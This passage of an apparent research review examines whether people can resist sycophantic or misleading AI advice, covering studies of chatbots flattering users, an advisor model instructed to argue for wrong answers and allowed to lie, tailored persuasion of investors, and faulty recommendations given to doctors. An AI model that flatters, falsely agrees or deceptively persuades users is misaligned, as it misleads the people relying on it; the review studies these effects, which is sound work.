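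Opinions changed in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. Like an average, this figure doesn't separate views that softened from views that hardened. Naveed and Fain also report that opinions became stronger in 19% of discussions with the objective version and in 26 to 28% with each of the other three. The gap suggests that an ordinary chatbot may already entrench people's views more than an objective one would, and that extra sycophancy adds little. However, each version had only about 50 users, and the researchers did not report a significance test for these percentages.

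People's confidence in their opinion fell in 4% of discussions with the ordinary version of the chatbot and 10% with the strongly sycophantic one. A few people may have recognized the flattery and begun to doubt themselves, but a difference this small could also be due to chance.

### Users who test their chatbots

Some people actively check chatbots for sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users recognised sycophancy by stock phrases, such as praise for the question at the start of a reply. Others ran small experiments. One user proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it supported them all. Users also put the same question to other chatbots, or repeated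 the question with a different slant.

Asking a question again with the opposite slant is a good test because it can expose agreement that contains no praise. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot will probably agree either way. A user who sees only one of these answers can't tell from it that the chatbot would also have agreed with the opposite.

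After noticing sycophancy, many users tried to reduce it. They told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, or worded questions without revealing which answer they wanted. If this works, the user receives a less sycophantic reply, which is useful but different from resisting a sycophantic one. Someone good at writing such prompts might be as easily swayed as anyone else when they forget to use them.

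Other users skipped the compliments and read the rest. That may work against praise, but if the chatbot has also adopted their opinion, these users still read sycophantic text. Some users did not want the sycophancy removed. By the researchers' rough count, 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, often because users had found it comforting in a crisis, and 9% was negative.

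Noshin and colleagues analysed what people wrote about sycophancy and did not measure how far it had swayed them. People who never notice sycophancy are unlikely to post about it, and those who do notice may do so only after it has influenced them. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one user that a project would succeed. After learning that the chatbot tended to please people, the user lost that confidence and the motivation to continue the project.

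## Self-rated persuadability tested against a persuasive chatbot

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured both how people describe themselves and how far a chatbot persuaded them. This is close to a direct test of whether people who claim to resist AI flattery really do. But the participants described their general habits and tastes, not their resistance to AI, and the chatbot argued for an answer instead of flattering their existing views.

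### Five conversations with an advisor

In each of four experiments, people answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. There were 30 questions in each of the first three experiments and 24 in the fourth. Every question had two possible answers, and people rated their confidence in their choice from 0 to 100%. The researchers had picked questions that many people get wrong. For example, if someone in a canoe on a swimming pool moves a rock from the canoe into the water, the water level goes down, but only 19% of students in a trial run said so. In the first experiment, people got 49% of the questions right, which is no better than guessing.

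Each person then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", spending up to five minutes on each question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5 and the participants were psychology students. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and allowed it to lie. They told the students that the advisor might not always be correct.

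The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong one every time with others. In the first two experiments, a third group had an advisor that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always argued against the student's original answer. Only some students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many students switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

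| Final question | Saw correct answers? | Advisor always right before | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was sure and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was sure and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

Students learned to discount a bad advisor only if they saw the correct answers. Without this feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the difference between 38% and 48% is not significant). The third experiment is the stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned who got feedback. Its advisor also had a harder task, which was to talk students out of correct answers they held with 95% confidence on average.

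Other students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message naming the advisor's answer. The message persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, using adults recruited online who all got feedback. When the advisor disagreed with participants in the first conversation, 83% gave in to GPT-5 and 50% to a human. After four right answers, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people in the final conversation, but after a mixed record it persuaded 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained, although one of their later comparisons showed some gain.

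Someone who asks a chatbot about an essay or a quarrel rarely sees a correct answer afterwards, so the results without feedback are probably the better guide to how people respond to flattery.

### What 3.9 points are worth

At the end of each of the first three experiments, students filled in the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II). They rated their agreement with 30 statements, three for each of ten traits that earlier research had linked to being easy to persuade. The traits include poor self-control, buying what others approve of, a good opinion of advertising and a low need for cognition.

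Jones and colleagues pooled the three experiments and looked at the cases where the advisor disagreed with the student. For each standard deviation that a student scored higher on the scale, the advisor's chance of success rose by 3.9 percentage points. It was therefore 7.8 points higher for a student one standard deviation above the mean than for a student one standard deviation below it. Applied to the average success rates in the final conversations, that gives these figures:

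| | Average | One standard deviation less persuadable | One standard deviation more persuadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Experiment 2 | 89% | 85% | 93% |
| Experiment 3, conversations | 42% | 38% | 46% |
| Experiment 3, one-line messages | 17% | 13% | 21% |

These are illustrations, because the 3.9-point gap is an average over all the disagreements. The gap is probably somewhat smaller where nearly everyone or hardly anyone switched.

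Suppose a developer can warn only half of its users and picks those who score above average on the scale. If the chatbot succeeded as often as it did in the third experiment's conversations, it would persuade about 45% of that half and 39% of the other half. The warnings would then reach about 54% of the people it was going to persuade, compared with 50% if the developer picked users at random. By comparison, feedback cut the always-wrong advisor's success rate from 48% to 21%.

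The link is unlikely to be pure chance (p = 0.005), but the data are consistent with a size anywhere from about 1 to 7 points per standard deviation.

Most of the scale's predictive power came from need for cognition. Students who scored one standard deviation lower on this trait were 3.9 points easier to persuade, a difference as large as the whole scale's. After a correction for testing ten traits, need for cognition still predicted how far students' confidence moved toward the advisor's answer, but its link to whether they switched fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). No other trait was significant after the correction.

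The British students in Douglas and colleagues' survey believed that advertisements are less likely to sway people who enjoy hard thinking. If people call themselves hard to persuade for this reason, the new result gives them a little support. Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting the advisor took effort because its arguments were fluent and packed with information. A compliment contains much less to think through, so enjoying hard thinking might help less against flattery.

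### Doubts about the link

Students filled in the scale after the conversations, so being persuaded may have shaped their answers. Someone who has just lost several arguments about physics may be more willing to agree that they avoid situations where they have to think in depth. Learning that the advisor had fooled them probably doesn't fully explain the link, which was about as large in the second experiment, where nobody saw the correct answers. But that experiment was too small to settle this alone.

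A person can also score high without calling themselves easy to persuade. Researchers use the answers to predict who is persuadable, but none of the 30 statements mentions AI or is about how readily a person changes their mind, and one is about wanting to visit another planet or the moon. The scale therefore tests whether people's descriptions of their habits predict persuasion, which only partly tests whether they know how resistant they are.

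Jones and colleagues found the link weak and inconsistent within single experiments, but the estimates were positive and similar in size in all three. Only the third experiment, with 420 students, was large enough to distinguish its estimate from zero. By a rough calculation from the pooled result, an experiment with 123 students, like the first, would detect a link this strong only about a quarter of the time.

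A harder problem is that every student got advice, so T is always 1 in the regression from the first section, as it was in the broccoli and foster care studies. Students who dislike hard thinking may change their answers more often whenever someone asks them twice, with or without advice. The researchers could have checked this by asking some students again without advice. Their analysis also seems to include the students who saw only a one-line message, so it may partly reflect how readily people defer to a bare answer.

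Even if students who enjoy hard thinking do resist the advisor more, they may not have better judgment, because the advisor was sometimes right when it disagreed. Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether the advisor was right, but they don't report whether these students resisted wrong answers more than right ones. If they resisted both equally, they were more stubborn and no better at judging the arguments.

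### Being sure and being trained

People's confidence in a particular answer was more informative than the scale. Jones and colleagues pooled first and final conversations with chatbots from all four experiments and estimated how often people would switch answers, depending on how sure they had been and whether they had been right.

| First answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% switch | 60% switch |
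| Wrong | 83% switch | 77% switch |

Confidence helped people keep right answers and did little to stop them accepting corrections. The 6-point drop for wrong answers was not significant.

Unsure people also switch more often without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues assume that someone who is 50% confident would switch 25% of the time by chance, and someone 90% confident only 5%. After subtracting those chance switches, the advisor persuaded 76% of the less confident people who had been right and 58% of the more confident ones. For people who had been wrong, the figures are 77% and 76%, so on this assumption confidence in a wrong answer gave essentially no protection.

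This pattern would be useful to people if they could tell which of their confident answers were right, but 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The share would probably be lower for ordinary questions, since the researchers had looked for difficult ones. Still, a person who feels certain while arguing with a chatbot can't tell from the feeling alone whether they are resisting a falsehood or a correction. Even people who were 90% sure and right gave in more often than not.

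Training in the subject did not predict resistance. People rated how much they had studied physics, logic and probability, from "none" to "advanced". Those who reported more study were more confident and more accurate on questions from that field, but they were not significantly harder to persuade (p = 0.40 across the three fields). In probability, people with more training were persuaded slightly more, but with several tests run, this could easily be due to chance.

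This is weak evidence about experts, because only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". Accuracy was also only about 2 percentage points higher with each extra step on the five-point training scale, so people with more training had little special knowledge to help them resist persuasion. The result does show that a user who says "I've studied this" may be no harder to persuade on a puzzle that most people get wrong.

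### Following an advisor they rated poorly

In the closing survey, people rated how likely they would be to follow the advisor's recommendations if they needed advice in a real situation, which is nearly a self-rating of resistance to that particular AI. In the first experiment, students whose advisor had been wrong in all four earlier conversations gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed the advisor in the final conversation.

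The contrast is less stark than it looks because students had been very unsure about the final question, and by the researchers' formula about 40% would have switched by chance. The advisor therefore added roughly 20 percentage points. In the third experiment, when students were sure of their answer, an advisor with the same record and feedback persuaded only 21%. Jones and colleagues also compare averages. They don't report whether the students who gave the lowest ratings were the ones who had held out, as ranking validity requires. Their data are public, so other researchers could check.

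Noticing errors had even less effect without feedback. In the second experiment, students thought the always-wrong advisor had made more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but were just as likely to follow it. Students were also poor at guessing the advisor's motives. After four wrong answers with feedback, they thought it about equally likely that the advisor had made mistakes (5.7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9). Persuasion knowledge would have helped them little, because they couldn't tell whether the advisor was misleading them deliberately or was just a bad source.

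The conversations also contained flattery, although the researchers had not asked for it. They used a language model to label the conversations, and about a third of those with the chatbot were labeled as containing compliments on the person's intelligence or reasoning. In disagreements, the advisor succeeded more often when it flattered. The link was strongest for flattery in the advisor's first message, which was associated with 2.5 times the odds of success. If an advisor persuaded 70% of people without early flattery, that would correspond to about 85% with it. The advisor was complimenting people while arguing that they were wrong, so this flattery was praise without agreement.

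The link between flattery and persuasion is only a correlation. The study didn't assign flattery at random, and a chatbot may compliment people who already seem willing to listen. Such links can be misleading, as they were for advisors that validated a person's point before correcting it, with a phrase such as "I see why you'd think that". These advisors succeeded less often, but probably because they used validation on people who were resisting, not because it put people off. That link disappeared once the researchers accounted for other features of the conversation. The link with flattery remained, and it also held after they accounted for the length of the person's opening message and whether it expressed disagreement. But flattery clearly isn't necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5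 on the same questions.

### Asking people about AI influence

In at least one questionnaire, the Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS), people rate their own ability to resist AI's influence. The scale covers skills with AI more broadly, but it includes three statements on what it calls persuasion literacy, each rated from 0 to 10. As reproduced in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), one is "I can prevent an AI from influencing me in my everyday decisions". The other two are about not letting AI influence one's decisions and realising when it does.

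These are much closer to self-rated resistance than anything in the StP-II, but they mix the ability to notice a chatbot's influence with the ability to resist it. Someone may notice the influence and still go along with it. A person who never uses AI, or who ignores good advice, could also score high, though neither habit is what "literacy" suggests.

People can rate themselves very highly on these statements. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which 14 people took a course on thinking with AI. Before the course, they rated themselves the equivalent of 8.5 out of 10 for persuasion literacy, but only 5.7 for understanding AI. Afterwards, their ratings had risen significantly on all of the scale's nine dimensions except persuasion literacy, perhaps because it had so little room to rise. These are self-ratings, so they don't measure whether AI could influence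 the participants.

Sekwenz and colleagues had nearly everything needed to test people's beliefs about their own persuadability. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social network by choosing the law that each post broke. Two thirds of the participants had help from an AI, which was right about one illegal post and wrong about another. When the AI was wrong, 46% of people chose the right law if it recommended one law and gave a reason, compared with 74% if it listed arguments for and against several laws and made the wrong one look strongest.

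Participants filled in MAILS before the task, so the AI's advice couldn't have affected their self-ratings. But the researchers used the scale only as a control variable, to check that the difference between the two kinds of help remained. Like the invented averages in the first section, this can't show whether people who claimed to resist AI were less misled by it. The researchers could have examined that by testing whether the effect of wrong advice depended on people's scores on the persuasion items.

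Another experiment used the three items to predict how readers' views of an author change when they learn that AI was involved. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan rate the author of a text, then told them that AI had written or edited part of it and asked for new ratings. The larger the AI's supposed share, the more the ratings fell. But among people with higher persuasion literacy, the share had less effect on how caring the author seemed and on whether they wanted further contact. People who said they could resist AI's influence were therefore more relaxed about AI-written text in these two respects. The experiment can't show whether such text would also sway them more. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) did measure persuasion, alongside two similar items.

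In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people judge products from a description, an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews. People said afterwards that the reviews were more helpful, yet the summary sometimes changed their judgments more, especially if they read it first. Wang and colleagues think this suggests people underestimate how much they rely on AI. They may be right, but someone can find a summary less helpful and still know that it changed their judgment. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided with the reviews, which fits their stated preference.

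*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured both how far an AI's answer moved people's beliefs and how much people felt it had influenced them. People felt more influenced by a confident answer than by an unsure one. But people who feel influenced don't necessarily resist. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people noticed that an AI was tailoring its arguments to their situation and said it influenced them, but it still persuaded them.

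People's past behavior may predict their resistance better than their self-ratings do. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people who had resisted a chatbot's deceptive arguments were much less likely to give in to it later. No such pattern appeared with human persuaders. These people may have been more resistant from the start, or they may have caught the chatbot deceiving them once and stopped trusting it.

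## Expertise and wrong or slanted AI advice

Researchers use "expertise" to mean three things, so results that seem to conflict may be about different things. Subject knowledge is what a person knows about the topic, which researchers test or infer from training and years of practice. Knowledge of AI is what a person knows about how AI systems work and fail. Self-rated expertise is a person's own statement that they have either kind of knowledge, and it may reflect only confidence. It is the closest of the three to a claim of resistance, such as a doctor saying that a chatbot couldn't mislead them about medicine. Subject knowledge is the most likely reason for such a claim to be true.

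### Investors and a tailored argument

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers had chosen them so that no ranking was clearly right. Each person then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers had assigned in advance regardless of the person's own.

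The AI used the same evidence with everyone, but for half the people it tied its arguments to their age, job, income, values and other personal details. Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and about doubled the odds of a larger move toward the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38).

People noticed the tailoring. They rated how much the AI drew on their personal situation at 5.57 out of 7 with tailoring and 3.39 without it. They also felt more influenced when the advice was tailored (5.20 against 4.46), but their opinions of the AI and its advice did not differ significantly. Noticing the tailoring therefore didn't cancel its effect, though it may have weakened it. Rahman and colleagues don't report whether, among people who got tailored arguments, those who noticed the tailoring most were persuaded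 least.

Doubting the AI's advice wasn't enough to resist it either. People whose initial rankings were furthest from the AI's thought its advice was less correct than others did, but they moved further toward it, partly because they had further to go.

Before the conversation, everyone rated their own investment experience as beginner, intermediate, advanced or expert. Nobody tested their knowledge, but the ratings probably reflect some real experience. The table compares the 88 people who chose "advanced" or "expert" with the other 152. Its first row shows how many places closer, in total, people moved the three companies to their positions in the AI's ranking.

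| | Higher self-rated expertise | Lower self-rated expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Movement toward the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 0.96 | 1.40 |
| Changed their ranking | 38.6% | 52.0% |
| Felt influenced (1 to 7) | 4.29 | 5.14 |
| Gain in confidence (on a scale of 0 to 100) | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Thought the AI ethical and sincere (0 to 7) | 5.46 | 4.75 |

People with higher self-rated expertise moved their rankings about a third less, even though they thought the AI was more ethical and sincere. They did not trust its competence significantly more. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the last three differences in the table were still significant, but the differences in what people did with their rankings were not. The p-value for movement rose from 0.03 to 0.17.

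This is still one of the better tests of whether people who claim expertise are harder to sway. In the studies by Briñol and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, people who often change their minds anyway could look easy to persuade. In this study, the AI's ranking was unrelated to the person's own, so someone who reshuffled the companies at random would end up no closer to it on average. The gap of 0.44 places therefore estimates how much less the AI influenced people with higher self-rated expertise, which is what d measures in the regression from the first section. The data are consistent with a gap anywhere from almost zero to about 0.85 places.

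Rahman and colleagues found no reliable evidence that tailoring worked less well on people who rated their expertise higher, but a sample of 240 people is too small to rule out a difference.

### Students with a chatbot that agreed with them

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested sycophantic agreement, whereas the AI in the investment study argued for its own ranking. The researchers asked each of 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning models, one with help from a sycophantic chatbot and the other with help from a chatbot that corrected mistakes. The students described themselves as familiar with the subject but not expert, and they got about three out of five questions right on a short quiz.

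Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not significantly different from no improvement. Students relied on both chatbots about equally often, but spent 47% of their time following unhelpful advice with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the correcting one.

Students still rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable. Only 7 of the 24 described a difference related to sycophancy when asked to compare them. Some of the others noticed a difference but blamed the way they had asked their questions. One student said that spotting wrong information is easy "if you are well-versed in the field", but hadn't been able to do it here.

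The contrast between the chatbots was unusually strong. The researchers told the sycophantic chatbot never to correct the student. They gave both chatbots a list of the student's likely misconceptions, which made the other chatbot correct students more than usual. They also encouraged students to say what they thought was wrong with the model, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with.

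The study had no experts, so it can't show that novices are easier to mislead than experts. Quiz scores didn't predict which students noticed the sycophancy, but only seven noticed it, so a link would have been hard to find. Bo and colleagues controlled for quiz scores when they analysed students' beliefs about the task, but did not test whether sycophancy did less harm to students who knew more.

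The researchers did test whether using chatbots often made a difference. Students rated their confidence in statements about the task, and the researchers scored these ratings from −100 (sure and wrong) to 100 (sure and right). They estimated that sycophancy lowered the scores of lighter chatbot users by about 22 points and those of heavier users by only about 4. Practice with chatbots could therefore protect people, but the regression includes the interaction (dTS) without the general difference between heavy and light users (cS). If heavy users learn more from any chatbot, this omission will make them look more resistant to sycophancy. The estimate is also only about two standard errors from zero.

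Subject knowledge could also help because experts have fewer false beliefs about their subject for a sycophantic chatbot to agree with. Bo and colleagues had an AI judge compare their chatbots' answers to 80 questions that contained a mistaken idea. It rated the correcting chatbot more accurate in 68% of cases and the sycophantic one in 23%. On 80 questions without a mistaken idea, the two did about equally well. This suggests that experts could come to less harm than novices even if they are no better at resisting false agreement when they get it.

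### Doctors and faulty recommendations

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

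Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. Doctors with faulty recommendations also put the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% against 90.5%). Since only half of their cases contained errors, the drop in the cases with errors was probably about twice as large.

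The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not guarantee good diagnoses when the AI is wrong. It can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. A different kind of lesson might also work better. The 14-point difference reflects the loss of good advice as well as the effect of misleading advice. For example, a doctor who would score 90 with good advice and 75 alone would still score 15 points lower with faulty advice, even if they recognised it and ignored it completely.

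Other researchers have compared professionals with different amounts of experience, which is a rough measure of subject knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

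| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Some of their advantage may come from skill rather than resistance, since they might have rated more of those 12 mammograms correctly on their own. The table doesn't show whether they would have, because it only compares ratings made with wrong suggestions to ratings made with right ones.

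More training also seemed to help in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised experiment on written breast-imaging cases. The odds ratio for more training was 0.09, which would cut a 50% chance of being swayed to about 8%. But the study included only 20 trainee radiologists, so the true effect could be much smaller.

### Moving less or judging better

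An expert can resist wrong AI advice by recognising that it is wrong, or by ignoring AI advice in general. According to Medical Economics, highly trained experts distrust algorithms the most, so distrust may explain some of the resistance that appears to come from knowledge.

A study of doctors diagnosing ear infections suggests that experience can improve judgment. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely to accept the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong and to stick with their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. If experience had only made people more stubborn, the experienced doctors should have done worse than the others when the AI was right.

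Experts looking for signs of a disease of the oesophagus did less well. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, experts were less likely than non-experts to correct a mistake after a correct AI suggestion, and more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI had suggested the same one.

To separate resistance from skill, researchers need to know what each person thought before seeing the AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded the initial answers of 46 doctors who assess skin conditions. Each doctor answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with passages from the medical texts it cited. The doctors judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

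The AI raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, with gains at every level of experience. In the 48 cases where a doctor had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer 65% of the time. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the passages supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

Being able to check a claim is not always enough, because a passage can be about the right disease without supporting the AI's answer. But the doctors judged the passages after seeing that answer, so some may have been convinced by it first and then read the passages as supporting it. Chanda and colleagues don't report whether more experienced doctors were better at sticking to right answers, and 48 cases would be too few to tell.

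### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their participants had different ranges of expertise. Jones and colleagues found no significant link between self-reported study and resistance, but few of their participants reported advanced study. Among the investors, 37% called themselves advanced or expert. The radiologists varied even more in experience, and the advantage of experience was clearest among them.

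The tasks also differed. Having studied the subject barely helped people solve Jones and colleagues' puzzles, but radiologists learn to read mammograms, so experience gives them a better chance of spotting a wrong suggestion. The investors' task had no right answer. Experienced investors may have been swayed less because they already knew whether they preferred growth or safety, rather than because they saw through the AI's arguments.

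How the AI presents its answer probably matters too. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with an AI's prediction, which was wrong in 120 cases. By the researchers' strict definition, adopting the wrong prediction did harm in only 12 of those. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did much worse with wrong suggestions, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why.

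On this evidence, subject knowledge probably reduces the harm from wrong advice within that subject, but much of that harm remains. There is less evidence that self-rated expertise helps, with weak support from the investment study and none from the puzzle study. It is unclear whether knowledge of AI helps, because Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison.

### Flattery about the expert

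None of these studies tested whether experts resist praise, or agreement about their own conduct. Expertise may help less there, though this is conjecture. A radiologist can check an AI's suggestion against the mammogram, but someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to leave a sibling out of a party has no such independent evidence, and the chatbot has only their account. Knowing a subject also doesn't tell people how good they are at it. A surgeon may know exactly how an operation should go but have only a rough idea of how they compare with other surgeons.

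Experts might receive more flattery about their expertise. There is some evidence that what experts tell an AI changes what it tells them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that clinicians' own reasoning can steer an AI's advice for better or worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a short profile of the user made models agree more when they shouldn't. A chatbot might defer to a user who mentions being a cardiologist, and the cardiologist might believe it, but this is a guess. Experts often deserve praise for their judgment, which could make undeserved praise harder to notice.

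The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study could use their knowledge to defend a right answer when the AI disagreed. But when a sycophantic chatbot agrees with a wrong diagnosis, the doctor has already made the mistake despite their knowledge, and the chatbot gives them no reason to look again. Researchers could test how much this matters by asking specialists for a diagnosis, having a chatbot agree with the wrong ones, and randomly varying whether it also praises the specialist's reasoning.

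## Metacognitive skill: knowing when one is wrong

A doctor who felt unsure of a wrong diagnosis from the start may recheck it even after a chatbot endorses it. Psychologists call this self-monitoring metacognition, and it is a different skill from expertise. Two doctors can make the same number of mistakes while only one has a sense of which diagnoses are wrong. In theory, that doctor should be harder to mislead.

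### Confidence as a signal

Researchers measure metacognition by asking people many questions and recording how confident they are in each answer. Someone is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers they feel 70% sure of are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same person, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it doesn't separate them at all.

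A person can be well calibrated without having high sensitivity, and vice versa. Someone who gets 60% of answers right and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but has a sensitivity of only 0.5. Sensitivity is 1 for someone who is 99% sure of every right answer and 95% sure of every wrong one, even though they are badly overconfident.

Suppose Femi and Grace each answer 100 multiple-choice questions. Both get 60 right, and both feel sure of 60 answers and unsure of 40.

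| | Femi | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 50 | 36 |
| Sure and wrong | 10 | 24 |
| Unsure and right | 10 | 24 |
| Unsure and wrong | 30 | 16 |

Femi's sensitivity is 0.79. Grace is right 60% of the time whether she feels sure or not, so her sensitivity is 0.5. Suppose both keep the answers they are sure of and take an advisor's answers for the rest.

| Right answers out of 100 | Femi | Grace |
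|---|---|---|
| No advice | 60 | 60 |
| Advisor who is right 75% of the time | 80 | 66 |
| Advisor who is always wrong | 50 | 36 |

Femi gains more from the good advisor and loses less to the bad one. Grace would do better if she followed the good advisor on every question, which would give her 75. Real people are less consistent. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, initial confidence made people harder to talk out of right answers, but many still gave in.

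Sensitivity is also difficult to compare between people because it depends on how hard they find the questions. A person who is purely guessing can't tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones, however good their self-monitoring is. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, therefore recommend dividing a person's sensitivity by the best that someone could achieve at the same level of performance, a ratio they call metacognitive efficiency.

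### Overconfident news readers

In *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility* (2021), Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues studied whether people who overrate their skill at spotting false news are more exposed to it. They surveyed 8,285 Americans around the 2018 midterm elections. Respondents judged the accuracy of 12 headlines, four of them false, and the researchers ranked the respondents from 1 to 100 by how well they told true from false. Respondents also guessed their own rank among Americans.

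About 90% of participants thought they were above average. Three in four ranked themselves too high, and the average guess was 22 places too high. About 20% ranked themselves too high by 50 places or more, according to the University of Exeter. The worst quarter ranked themselves at about 63, and the best quarter at 74.

People clearly overrated themselves on average, but those who rated themselves higher did tend to perform slightly better. A later reanalysis in Lyons, King and Kaphingst (2025), *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, found correlations of 0.22 and 0.24 between people's guessed rank and their performance.

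The 2021 study defined overconfidence as a person's guessed rank minus their real rank. Browsing records showed that 6.5% of people in the first survey visited a false news site. People at the 95th percentile of overconfidence were about 6 percentage points more likely to do so than people at the 5th. The link was not significant in the second survey, which had browsing records for fewer people. Overconfident people were also worse at telling true from false claims about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination, and more willing to like or share false headlines, especially ones that suited their politics.

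These links may have little to do with self-knowledge. Overconfidence is a person's guessed rank minus their real rank, so people can score high on it just by being bad at judging news. People who misjudge headlines in a survey probably misjudge them elsewhere too. When Lyons and colleagues separated self-rating from real skill, skill was the stronger predictor. Among equally skilled people, those who rated themselves higher were more willing to share false headlines. But they did not favour false headlines over true ones any more than others did, so they may share more of everything.

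The 2025 study repeated the test with cancer news and 593 Americans. 57% ranked themselves too high, and the average error across the whole sample was 10 places too high. Overconfidence was again associated with visiting unreliable websites and believing false claims, but actual skill accounted for nearly all of this. People's self-ratings predicted neither outcome, even when analyzed alone. These results weaken the idea that overrating oneself is a danger in itself. They also don't support the idea that a high opinion of one's own skill is protective.

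Metacognitive sensitivity depends on confidence in each answer, so it differs from a general rating of one's own skill. Banerjee and colleagues came closer to measuring it when they found that people are more often right about headlines they feel sure of. However, this pattern came mainly from true headlines, and the results for false ones varied between samples. *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news* found that confidence did not reliably predict accuracy for ambiguous headlines but still influenced whether people wanted more information. People may therefore use their confidence to decide what to check even when it is a poor guide to accuracy.

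### Smarter with AI, but not wiser

Using a chatbot makes self-monitoring harder because people have to judge the chatbot's reasoning as well as their own. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 Americans to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Their paper, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, was later published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

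People using AI got about 13 problems right, three more than a large sample who solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study. But they thought they had got 16.5 right. People also overestimate themselves on this test without AI, but the researchers estimated that the bias was about twice as large with it. They found the same pattern in a second experiment with 452 people, which had its own group without AI and paid people for judging their performance accurately.

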